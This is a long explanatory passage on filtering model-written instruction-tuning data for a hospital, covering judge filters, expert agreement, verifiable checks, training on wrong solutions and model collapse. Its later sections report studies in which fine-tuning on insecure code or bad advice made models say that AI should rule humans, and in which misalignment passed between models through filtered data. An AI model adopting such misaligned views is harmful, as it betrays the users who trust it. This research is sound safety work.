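The best-known judge filter is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2023), which had ChatGPT rate every example in Alpaca from 0 to 5 for "accuracy" and then explain the rating. The prompt did not define accuracy or supply a reference answer. With a threshold of 4.5, the filter kept 9,229 of 52,002 examples (17.75%).

The result depended heavily on the threshold. At 4.0 the filter kept about 39,000 examples. Scores came in steps of half a point, so roughly 30,000 examples, more than half of Alpaca, must have scored exactly 4.

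The researchers trained LLaMA models on the 9,229 examples and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of models trained on all of Alpaca. The models trained on the filtered data did better on all four sets of test prompts, and they also did better than models trained on 9,000 examples drawn at random. Three people compared the larger models' answers on 160 prompts, and the filtered model won 63 times, lost 33 times and tied 64 times. Training on data from the looser filter gave better results than training on the full dataset on only two of the four sets.

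On tests with fixed answers the gains were smaller. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks:

| Training data | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 random examples | 36.9% | 31.9% |
| 9,229 filtered examples | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| All 52,002 examples | 40.9% | 33.0% |

On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, the model trained on the filtered data scored 2 points lower than the one trained on the full set. The filter also removed 88% of the examples that mentioned a programming language, leaving 85 of 718, and Chen and colleagues think this explains why the model did not improve at coding. A hospital with only a few examples about a rare drug could similarly lose most of them.

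### Comparisons with random and length-based selection

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) got better results with a much simpler rule, taking the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 both rated the model trained on these above one trained on the 1,000 examples that scored highest under the AlpaGasus method. GPT-3.5 had scored most of the long examples only 3.5, so a threshold of 4.5 would have removed them.

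GPT-4's tendency to favour long answers can't be the whole explanation. People who were told to ignore length preferred the model trained on long answers to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. On tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, the models trained on long answers did about as well as the AlpaGasus models or better.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared four selection methods, including AlpaGasus and the longest-answer rule, with random selection in more than 60 set-ups using four datasets. In a preference test scored by GPT-4, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. DEITA also scores examples with a model, but it skips those that closely resemble ones it has already chosen. The other results changed with sample size. One method was the best with 5,000 examples from a human-written dataset and the worst with 10,000.

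The results also depended on the choice of test. Random selection came last on MMLU alone but did much better on a wider set of tests. Filtering saved little money, because grading Alpaca with GPT-3.5 cost $12.66, while training on all of it cost $15.60.

Selection methods have also struggled on much larger pools. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested methods in which a model scores data without help from a stronger one, and nearly all struggled to clearly beat random selection. They left out judges like the one in AlpaGasus because grading so many examples would cost too much. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many methods did worse than random selection on pools of millions of examples. *ICLHerd* (2026) also describes random selection as a strong baseline.

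Two studies report more favorable results for judge models. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Llama 2 consistently performed better when trained on data filtered by DeepSeek-V3 than on randomly filtered data. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, ran a larger test with 4,000 prompts and about four answers to each. They used a DeepSeek model to score the answers, kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those. They trained 66 small models and had four other judges compare the results.

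When half of the prompts were kept, selection with a five-point scale beat random selection under all four judges, by about 5 to 11 extra wins per 100 prompts. Adjusting for length and formatting barely changed these gains. The five-point scale also beat choosing the longest answers under three of the four judges, although a length limit had cut off many of those answers.

These results may be better because the judge could pick the best of four answers to the same prompt. Alpaca has only one answer per instruction, so the AlpaGasus filter had to keep or drop each instruction and its answer together.

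Gondara and colleagues also show that the format of the score affects which examples are kept. When the judge could only accept or reject an answer, answers tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of prompts, and the one to keep was picked by chance. A scale of 0 to 100 helped less than its range suggests, because the judges gave mostly multiples of five, making it equivalent to a scale with 7 to 10 equally used levels. At the strictest setting, any two formats shared on average only 2% of the examples that either selected, but the trained models were too similar for the study to rank the formats. A judge's score may therefore help weed out bad examples without being precise enough to identify the best ones.

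Different judges can also pass different shares of the data at the same threshold. *Bagpiper* (2026), a project on audio data, kept examples with an average score above 3. A Qwen judge passed 75% of the pool, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b passed all of it.

### What the score measures

A judge model can score answers for accuracy without checking them against a source. *LuxIT* (2025), which presents a Luxembourgish dataset, used GPT-5-mini to score "factual accuracy" from 1 to 3. The score shows only whether the answer responds to the instruction factually and without contradictions, and the judge sees each instruction and answer in isolation. Without a source or a reference answer, it can rely only on what it learned in training, so it may pass answers that repeat its own misconceptions.

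The studies of selection mostly ask a different question, namely which examples make a better student. In October 2026, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures as predictors of this. One was the total length of an example. Another was how similar the embeddings of the prompt and answer were, and a third was how rare the answer's words were. The fourth was the response ratio:

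R = tokens in the answer / tokens in the prompt

For each measure, they sorted the examples from low to high, split them into three groups with about equal total tokens, and trained a separate model on each group. With two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), two datasets, four measures and three groups, that made 48 runs. They measured each model's perplexity on held-out data and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate its answers to 100 tasks.

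The response ratio was the most consistent predictor. Its top group reached the lowest perplexity, usually by a clear margin. For prompt-answer similarity, the middle group did better than the top group on one dataset. Claude's ratings separated the groups much less. In 24 further runs, removing examples with a high response ratio took away much of the apparent benefit of similarity, while removing examples with high similarity barely affected the response ratio's results.

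The explanation may be that the top group gave the model roughly ten times as much answer text to learn from. The groups had equal numbers of tokens, but going by the medians, answers made up about 6% of the tokens in the top group of one dataset and 0.6% in the other two groups. In the other dataset, the shares were about 36% and 3%.

The study used a single random seed and a tenth of each training set. Both datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, were made by people, and many of their answers are just "Yes", "positive" or an option letter. Answers written by language models are usually longer (those in Self-Instruct averaged 18.9 words), so the ratio may matter less for them.

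The ratio does not measure whether an answer is true. An answer that gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 40 grams has practically the same ratio as one that gives 4 grams, and the correct answer "Dodoma" has a low ratio. Necula and colleagues warn against using the ratio as a universal filter because it would undervalue short answers that are correct and useful. A filter can improve the student model without making the dataset more accurate, so a hospital would have to measure the model's performance and the dataset's accuracy separately.

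### How judges compare with experts

Three medical studies give some idea of how well models recognise true answers. In *ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025), a judge model marked answers to 417 questions about electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A human expert then checked a random subset and agreed with the judge on 80% of the answers. The expert accepted every answer in the subset that the judge had passed, and nearly half of those it had failed.

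If that subset was representative, the judge rejected about 40% of the answers, and half of those were good. As a filter, it would have kept about 75% of the good answers and none of the bad ones.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that a judge model was more lenient than human experts. Four models answered open-ended exam questions in Polish, and medical experts and a DeepSeek judge marked the answers, both with access to the official answers. Of 743 answers, the experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270, with a kappa of 0.649. These figures imply that the judge passed 83 answers that the experts rejected, about 31% of all those it passed, and failed 33 that the experts accepted.

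The experts agreed closely with one another on a shared set of control questions (kappa = 0.921), but only after the researchers excluded one annotator who often differed from the rest.

*MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find errors without a reference answer. Half of its 2,116 Chinese medical texts were correct, and the other half each contained a single factual error. One of the incorrect texts lists the usual symptoms of varicose veins and adds "intermittent cardiac arrest". Twenty models had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, where.

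He and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty texts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model scored 0.714 on the yes-or-no question, and medical professionals averaged 0.752. Neither score is impressive, because flagging every text would score 0.667. On locating the error, the best model scored 0.686 and the professionals 0.701. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by removing the texts that all seven models in an earlier check had classified correctly. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

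The published scores allow a rough calculation of how each judge would work as a filter:

| Judge | Good items kept | Bad items kept |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-LLM judge | about 75% | none found |
| Polish exam judge | 85% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedFact, told to reason first | about 12% | about 6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B on MedFact, with no such prompt | about 96% | about 64% |

Given the same texts, Gemini flagged nearly all of them and Qwen flagged very few. Neither would make a good filter, because Gemini would discard most of a sound dataset and Qwen would miss nearly two-thirds of the faulty texts.

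Differences between the tasks help explain why judges err in different directions. A judge that compares an answer with a reference can fail a good answer for using different words, which may have happened with the electrocardiogram questions. It can also pass an answer that contains the expected phrase but has an error elsewhere. A senior physician examined 74 disagreements in the Polish study and identified six recurring patterns, including mistakes in unnecessary detail and invented medical terms that mixed Polish with English or Latin. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the judge relied too much on overlap with the official answer.

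A model prompted to find errors in a text without a reference may report errors that aren't there. He et al. call this "over-criticism". It became worse when several models debated a text, because each could suggest new possible errors.

The quality of the answers a judge passes also depends on how many were good to begin with. The Polish experts accepted only 30% of the answers, so there were many bad ones the judge could wrongly pass. If the same judge marked a set in which 80% were good, as in the electrocardiogram study, about 96% of the answers it passed would be good. An expert who checked a small sample of those might find no mistakes.

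Even a very strict threshold lets bad pairs through. *DKL* (2026) used a Llama judge to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those with a perfect 10, but about 29% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed still passed. In the MeditronFO audit, each judge missed half of the factual errors. A hospital can't tell from another study which way its own judge will err, but it can check by having a pharmacist mark a few hundred answers from both the accepted and the rejected pile.

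### Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

Other filters compare the answer with something outside the model. Each reaches only certain tasks:

| Check | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | Claims that a trusted text covers | Errors in the text, or a model's misreading of it |
| Running code | Programs with known correct results | Faults that the tests don't cover, or wrong tests |
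| Calculator | Arithmetic and unit conversions | A wrong formula or starting figure |
| Proof checker | Mathematics and software properties in a formal language | A formal statement that doesn't match the question |

Of these checks, only retrieval can test ordinary medical facts, but some retrieval filters do not test the answer at all. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (Lee, Cho and Yoo, 2023) describes a filter for a dataset called Corgi that retrieved three 256-word Wikipedia passages for each question. A model checked whether the passages were relevant to the question, and the pipeline dropped the example if they were not, which removed roughly 40% to 50% of the data. "Explain how antibiotics cure a cold" would probably pass, since Wikipedia covers both.

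A stricter filter checks the answer against the source passage. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for making training data, scores whether the source text supports each answer and rejects those below a threshold. The user can choose a different model as judge, to avoid overly lenient scores from the model that generated the answers. The check still relies on a model to compare the answer with the passage, but no longer on the model's recall of the fact. In *MedFact*, retrieved passages substantially improved the performance of the two models tested on both tasks. That was probably close to the best case, because the passages came from the same collection as the test texts.

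Running code gives a much more reliable result. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, re-ran every block of code in its examples. It discarded any example that crashed or whose stated output differed from the real one, because a student model could otherwise learn to make up results. *CRAFT* (2026) first removes examples whose code doesn't run, then those with empty or incomplete outputs. A group of judge models then checks the remaining examples for mismatches between the request and the code. Running the program checks first leaves the judges fewer examples to read. Of more than 100,000 generated examples, 15,100 were kept.

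Code that runs can still do the wrong thing, so checking it requires tests with correct expected results. Models often write these tests too, and the errors in X-Coder's tests show that the tests themselves need checking.

A calculator would have caught the error in the Alpaca answer that gave 34 divided by 5 as 6.4. It could also check the arithmetic in a child's dose, such as 300 milligrams for a 20-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, but not whether 15 is the right figure for that drug.

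In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean verify that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic, so a fluent but invalid argument fails. The check applies only to the formal statement. If the translation left out one of the question's conditions, the result could be a valid proof of something else. Proof checkers also cannot establish claims about the world, such as "Warfarin interacts with aspirin".

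### What open recipes use

Few developers publish enough detail to show which checks each part of their data went through. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most complete accounts. Its smaller reasoning model trained on about 2.27 million examples at the instruction-tuning stage:

| Part of the data | Examples | Main check on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems | 466,677 | The program passes tests written by GPT-4.1 |
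| Instructions with exact constraints | 358,915 | A program confirms that the answer meets the constraints |
| A "verified" public collection | 104,569 | Verified before the team obtained it |
| Mathematics from OpenThoughts3 | 752,997 | The reasoning and solution are complete |
| General chat | 89,854 | Rules and topic filters |

The first three rows make up 41% of the examples. A constraint might be a word limit or a banned word, so passing that check doesn't make the answer true. The published recipe includes no check on whether the final answers in the mathematics set, a third of the total, are right. DeepSeek R1 wrote the chat answers. The filters removed problems such as incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition and mentions of other developers, but none compared a chat answer with a source.

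The later stages of training follow a similar pattern. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier model that was trained first on examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards", which gives a reward only if the model's answer passes a check and so suits mathematics far better than advice.

Other recipes rely more on language models to control quality. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of legal models, first removes defective examples by rule, then has a general language model score the rest from 1 to 10 on qualities such as legal soundness and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese and English model trained without reinforcement learning. Its developers reused an older collection of instructions and answers, in which some synthetic examples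 were unclear or incomplete. They had gpt-oss-120b rewrite the synthetic examples, with prompts that asked for accurate and complete answers, but a prompt can't guarantee accuracy. They also had it write new mathematics problems modelled on 2,243 written by people.

A hospital's questions mostly resemble the chat portion of Olmo 3, where outside checks are weakest. The hospital could rewrite some of them so that a program can check the answers. If an answer must be a maximum dose in milligrams, a program can compare it with the hospital's own drug table, without a judge model. The same program could not check whether a reply to a worried patient includes the warning about liver disease in words the patient will understand.

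## What faulty answers do to the model trained on them

A hospital could skip much of this filtering if wrong answers did little harm to the student model. Several recent experiments suggest this is the case, at least when the student is learning to solve mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues defended GPT-3's faulty examples on similar grounds in 2022. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. Instruction tuning teaches it how to use that knowledge, and even a wrong answer can show it, for example, the right format for a reply or how to work through a problem in steps.

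Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned a language model into a competitive assistant by training it on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They proposed that this kind of training mostly teaches a model a style of interacting with users.

### Training on wrong solutions

The most direct test dates from October 2026. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3 4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 competition mathematics problems. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers. It found 22,222 solutions with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one, and the researchers trained separate copies of four small models on the two sets. These are the students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

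| Student | Before training | Trained on correct solutions | Trained on incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Three of the four students did almost as well with incorrect solutions as with correct ones, or slightly better. Llama lost 2.5 points.

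One incorrect solution suggests why. The problem is to find the product of 8/4, 12/8, 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. The solution simplifies the fractions and correctly cancels nearly everything, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2 instead of 502. A student can still learn the cancelling trick from it.

The students also don't seem to have memorised the wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on the training problems themselves, its accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. (There were more than eight incorrect solutions per problem on average, and they need not have agreed on an answer, so there was often no single wrong answer to memorise.)

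In another experiment, Qwen3 8B was trained only on 444 problems that it already solved at least seven times out of eight. It improved about as much as it did with 3,000 random problems. The model had little to learn about the answers to the 444, so most of the gain probably came from practice at writing out long, structured solutions.

Wrong solutions from a model can be better training material than correct ones from people. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, on 594 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The small model's best test score was 29% with human-written solutions, 38% with correct solutions from a larger Gemma model and 40% with incorrect ones.

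Chandra and colleagues think that model-written text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student model would write. They tested this by having the larger model paraphrase human-written solutions to harder problems. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 30% when trained on the originals, 34% when trained on the larger model's own correct solutions, and 37% when trained on the paraphrases. The poor results for human-written solutions therefore have more to do with style than with correctness.

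Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers while building the *OpenThoughts* reasoning data, and none gave a significant improvement. This may be why Olmo 3's recipe, which uses that data, includes no check on final answers in mathematics.

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of a model that already reasoned well. They trained it once on 1,000 solutions, whether or not the final answers were correct, and once on only the 421 with correct answers. Training on all 1,000 gave higher scores on two competition tests, 50.0% against 43.3% on AIME25 and 53.3% against 33.3% on HMMT25.

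### Confounded comparisons

The *Hint Tuning* result is weaker than it looks. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and filtering also removed many of the long solutions to hard problems. Each test has only 30 problems, so the difference on AIME25 amounts to two problems. The model scored 73.3% on AIME25 before this training, and training on either set lowered that score considerably, although the model then used far fewer words.

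Dataset size also affects some of the other results. Yu and colleagues found that adding incorrect solutions to a set of 512 correct ones raised a student's score from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the combined set had six times as many examples. Their main comparison is fairer because the incorrect set was only 16% larger, though its problems were probably harder on average.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared correct and incorrect training sets of the same size. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on either 50 correct or 50 incorrect solutions of similar length, all written by a reasoning model. On 256 competition problems, the student averaged 19.29% with the correct solutions and 21.21% with the incorrect ones. Other sets of 50 correct solutions also gave scores of about 21%, so the incorrect solutions worked about as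 well as correct ones. With 50 human-written solutions, the student scored at most 5.5%.

The finding therefore holds when the sets are equal in size, but it is less clear which errors it covers. Yu and colleagues warn that many of their incorrect solutions were nearly right, because a competent model wrote them and a program sorted them by final answer alone. Chandra and colleagues read ten incorrect solutions from the larger Gemma model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four had fundamentally flawed reasoning. The "correct" and "incorrect" sets in such experiments may therefore differ less in reasoning quality than their labels suggest.

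Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with solutions that had correct final answers and trained the 2-billion-parameter student on each mixture:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Best score on competition mathematics |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
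| 100% | 8% |

Before training, the student scored 12% without any worked examples in its prompt, so training it only on flawed reasoning was worse than not training it. Chandra and colleagues cite similar results from Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are harmed by even a few logical errors that corrupt every later step.

Correct answers also mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, since a student can learn little else from arithmetic that misses the target. Students trained on incorrect solutions scored 16% to 21%, and those trained on correct ones scored 34% to 38%.

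The same may be true of an answer about medicines that consists of a single wrong dose. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with science questions and again found little difference between training on correct and incorrect solutions. Qwen3 4B scored 34.8% on GPQA after training on the correct ones and 36.4% after training on the incorrect ones. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B scored 22.0% and 24.5%, no better than guessing, so its scores don't show scientific knowledge. Reasoning helps on these tests, and none of the experiments checked whether a student repeated a particular false fact from its training data.

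### Facts the student does not know

If tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it already knows, training it on facts it does not know could harm the model even if those facts are true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2, a Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

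The researchers first estimated which questions the model could already answer. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested the trained models on other questions.

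The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. While it had learned few of the unknown ones, they did no measurable harm. As it learned more of them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of a training set is unknown to the model, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

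The losses were much larger when every training fact was unknown to the model. After a few passes through the training data, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best before training, but after 50 passes it answered only 55.8%. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at questions about who founded a company, though the effect was less than half as large as on questions of the same kind as the training data.

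The way training works may partly explain the order of events. Training reduces a loss to which each token adds −ln p, where p is the probability the student gives that token. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Once the student has learned the familiar answers, most of the remaining loss comes from the unfamiliar ones, so with further training it mainly memorises those.

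Researchers disagree about why this damages other knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most of the harm to interference between similar facts. After a model learned that the made-up city Bergadena is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the made-up place was named with a code, "Loc_fcfb42", the same training caused no such mistakes. This difference is hard to explain by a general habit of guessing, which should develop whatever the place is called. But interference between similar facts does not easily explain why learning about locations affected questions about founders, so both may play a part.

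*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another possible symptom, in which names from the answers to newly learned facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned a lot about one drug might therefore name it in answers about other drugs.

For the hospital, the easiest precaution is to stop training early, since the harm came late, but the student will then have learned few of the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions in the half-unknown set with "I don't know". The trained model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all the questions, it got about 36% right and 22% wrong, whereas the ordinary model got 43% right and 57% wrong. A hospital would probably accept fewer right answers in exchange for far fewer wrong ones.

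Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model on very short answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, extended the idea to the longer answers typical of instruction data. They used a model to break the answers in 3,468 human-written examples into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the student, Qwen3 4B, five questions twice each. They kept the claim if the student's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. A model then rewrote the answers without the rejected claims, and about 79% of the factual claims remained.

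They compared this with several alternatives by asking each trained model for biographies of 500 people and checking the claims against Wikipedia:

| Training answers | Claims that were supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the student before tuning, unchecked | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Written by the student, then checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
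| Human-written, reduced to what the student could recall | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

The last method cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported ones. Much of the improvement came from the model refusing to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues found that the ordinary model had made things up about nearly all of those people.

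The model also refused some questions it should have answered. On a test that mixes ordinary questions with questions about invented things, it refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% for the model trained on the original answers. But 37% of its refusals were on answerable questions, compared with 32% of the other model's.

In a further experiment, they varied the share of known claims in the answers and kept the questions and the number of refusals in the training data fixed. The share of claims in the biographies that were supported was 51.8% after training on only known claims, 39.5% after training on half known and half unknown, and 39.1% after training on only unknown claims. Gekhman and colleagues' formula would predict a steady decline, but nearly all of the drop came from making the first half of the claims unknown. If this holds more widely, dataset makers may gain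 little from removing unknown claims unless they remove most of them. This is only one experiment with one small model, and the answers in the three sets also differed in length.

### Whether to use the student's own answers

These results partly favour the original Self-Instruct design, because a model that writes its own training answers will mostly use facts it can already recall. Alpaca's training answers came from a stronger model, so some of them probably contained facts that the model being trained had never learned.

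Training a student model on answers in its own style may also help. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, report that Qwen3 4B scored 92.5% on grade-school mathematics before further training. Training on the dataset's human-written solutions lowered its score to 83.1%, while training on its own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The human-written solutions were correct, but they moved the model away from a style that already suited it.

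But a model's own answers often contain claims it hasn't learned, as the birthday guesses showed. Becker and colleagues got no improvement from unchecked self-written answers, and their better self-written data depended on the comparison with Wikipedia. A test of whether the student "knows" a claim would also pass any misconception it has learned, such as the advice to tilt the head back for a nosebleed. The most successful method in Becker and colleagues' table started with an answer written by a person and kept only the claims that the student could also recall, so a misconception survived only if it appeared in both the person's answer and the student's recall.

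Writing from source documents has the opposite problem. The hospital's leaflets contain true facts, but many of them will be new to the student, especially those about rare drugs. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a model was less factual after training on answers from a version of itself with access to retrieved text than after training on answers it produced alone. The extra facts in the retrieved text are a likely reason.

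A hospital that wants its model to memorise the leaflets should therefore also test whether the model has lost older knowledge. Including the leaflet in the model's input during both training and use avoids much of the problem.

### Wrong advice in one subject

Besides causing more mistakes, training on some kinds of wrong answer can change how a model behaves towards its users. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to them.

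A control experiment kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a computer security class. The model trained on this data did not become misaligned. Misalignment therefore depended on the assistant seeming to harm someone who trusted it, not on the faulty code alone.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, it became misaligned in unrelated conversations. They traced this partly to a pattern in the model's internal activity that is also associated with morally dubious characters in its training text. One explanation is that training can more easily shift the model toward a general character who would give such advice than teach it each piece of bad advice separately.

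In training data that mixed good and bad advice, the share of bad advice needed to cause misalignment ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour in the misaligned models.

In the audit of Self-Instruct, an older dataset, 42% of the answers were invalid, which is within that range. But many of them were off-topic, incomplete or in the wrong form, and those faults are unlike misleading medical advice. In MeditronFO, a clinician found factual errors in 10% of the items and unsafe recommendations in 6.7%, both well below 25%. The OpenAI experiments also used answers that a model had been told to get wrong, and nobody has shown that ordinary mistakes at ordinary rates have the same effect.

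A hospital should still check how errors are distributed. A large dataset with an average error rate of 10% could contain a section on one subject in which most of the advice is harmful, perhaps because the generator misread a table of doses. If the hospital trained a separate model on that section alone, the share of bad advice could exceed the threshold.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Even after a filter removes every wrong or harmful answer, the remaining data may pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a generator to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

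A repeat of the experiment used a generator that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, while students trained on numbers from a normal generator almost never did. Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems also passed on misalignment, even though a filter had kept only those with correct answers.

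A judge model or a pharmacist would find nothing wrong with such examples, because the signal is spread over many small choices that mean nothing to a reader. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model starts with the same parameters as the generator, a small enough training step on the generator's output moves the student towards the generator, whatever the output is about. The effect mostly disappeared when the two came from different base models.

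This is an argument against self-written data, which otherwise has the advantage of containing facts the model already knows. The argument applies to general traits of the generator, such as preferences or misalignment. The experiments did not test whether a wrong belief about one drug could spread this way. Inspecting the output is not enough, so a developer that generates data with its own models can reduce the risk by testing the generator's behaviour before using its output.

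### Repeated rounds of training

Developers now train new models partly on the output of older ones, so faults could build up over several generations, a decline researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that when each model learns from the previous one's output, rare content gradually disappears. If one answer in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of including none about it. A model trained only on such a sample would learn nothing about that disease, and neither would later models trained only on its output.

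Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that a model's errors stay bounded if developers keep the original human data and add the generated data to it. But Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue that the model can still decline as long as generated data remains a fixed share of the total. Feng and colleagues (2025) found that selecting the data with a verifier can prevent collapse.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how good the verifier must be. Let p be the share of right answers that one generation of the model gives. As before, the filter passes a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Suppose that training also loses a little each time, so that the next model's accuracy is only 1 − ε times the share of right answers in its data. Then

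next p = (1 − ε) × pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If t equals f, the filter is useless and accuracy shrinks by the factor 1 − ε in every round. With a loss of 5% per round, a model that starts at 80% falls to 62% after five rounds and keeps falling. With a better filter, accuracy settles at

((1 − ε)t − f) / (t − f)

which is above zero if (1 − ε)t is greater than f. A filter that passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would hold accuracy at 91% indefinitely. One that passes 90% and 88% would only slow the decline.

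The calculation treats all questions alike, so it does not show which subjects the data covers. If the generator never answers a question about a rare drug correctly, a perfect filter removes every example about that drug, and the remaining data is accurate but covers fewer subjects.

Luo, Huang and colleagues studied this narrowing in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (July 2026). They ran five rounds in which a model wrote new instructions and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini checked and corrected the answers. In each round, they added the new examples to all the earlier ones, including the original human data, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on everything. Because GPT-5 mini checked and corrected the answers for every method, the comparison mainly tests the instructions.

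The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. KITE is the researchers' own method.

| Student | Before training | Human data only | Human data and Self-Instruct | Human data and KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
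| Llama 3 8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |

None of the five student models collapsed after five rounds of Self-Instruct, but all of them did worse than with the human data alone, each by less than one point.

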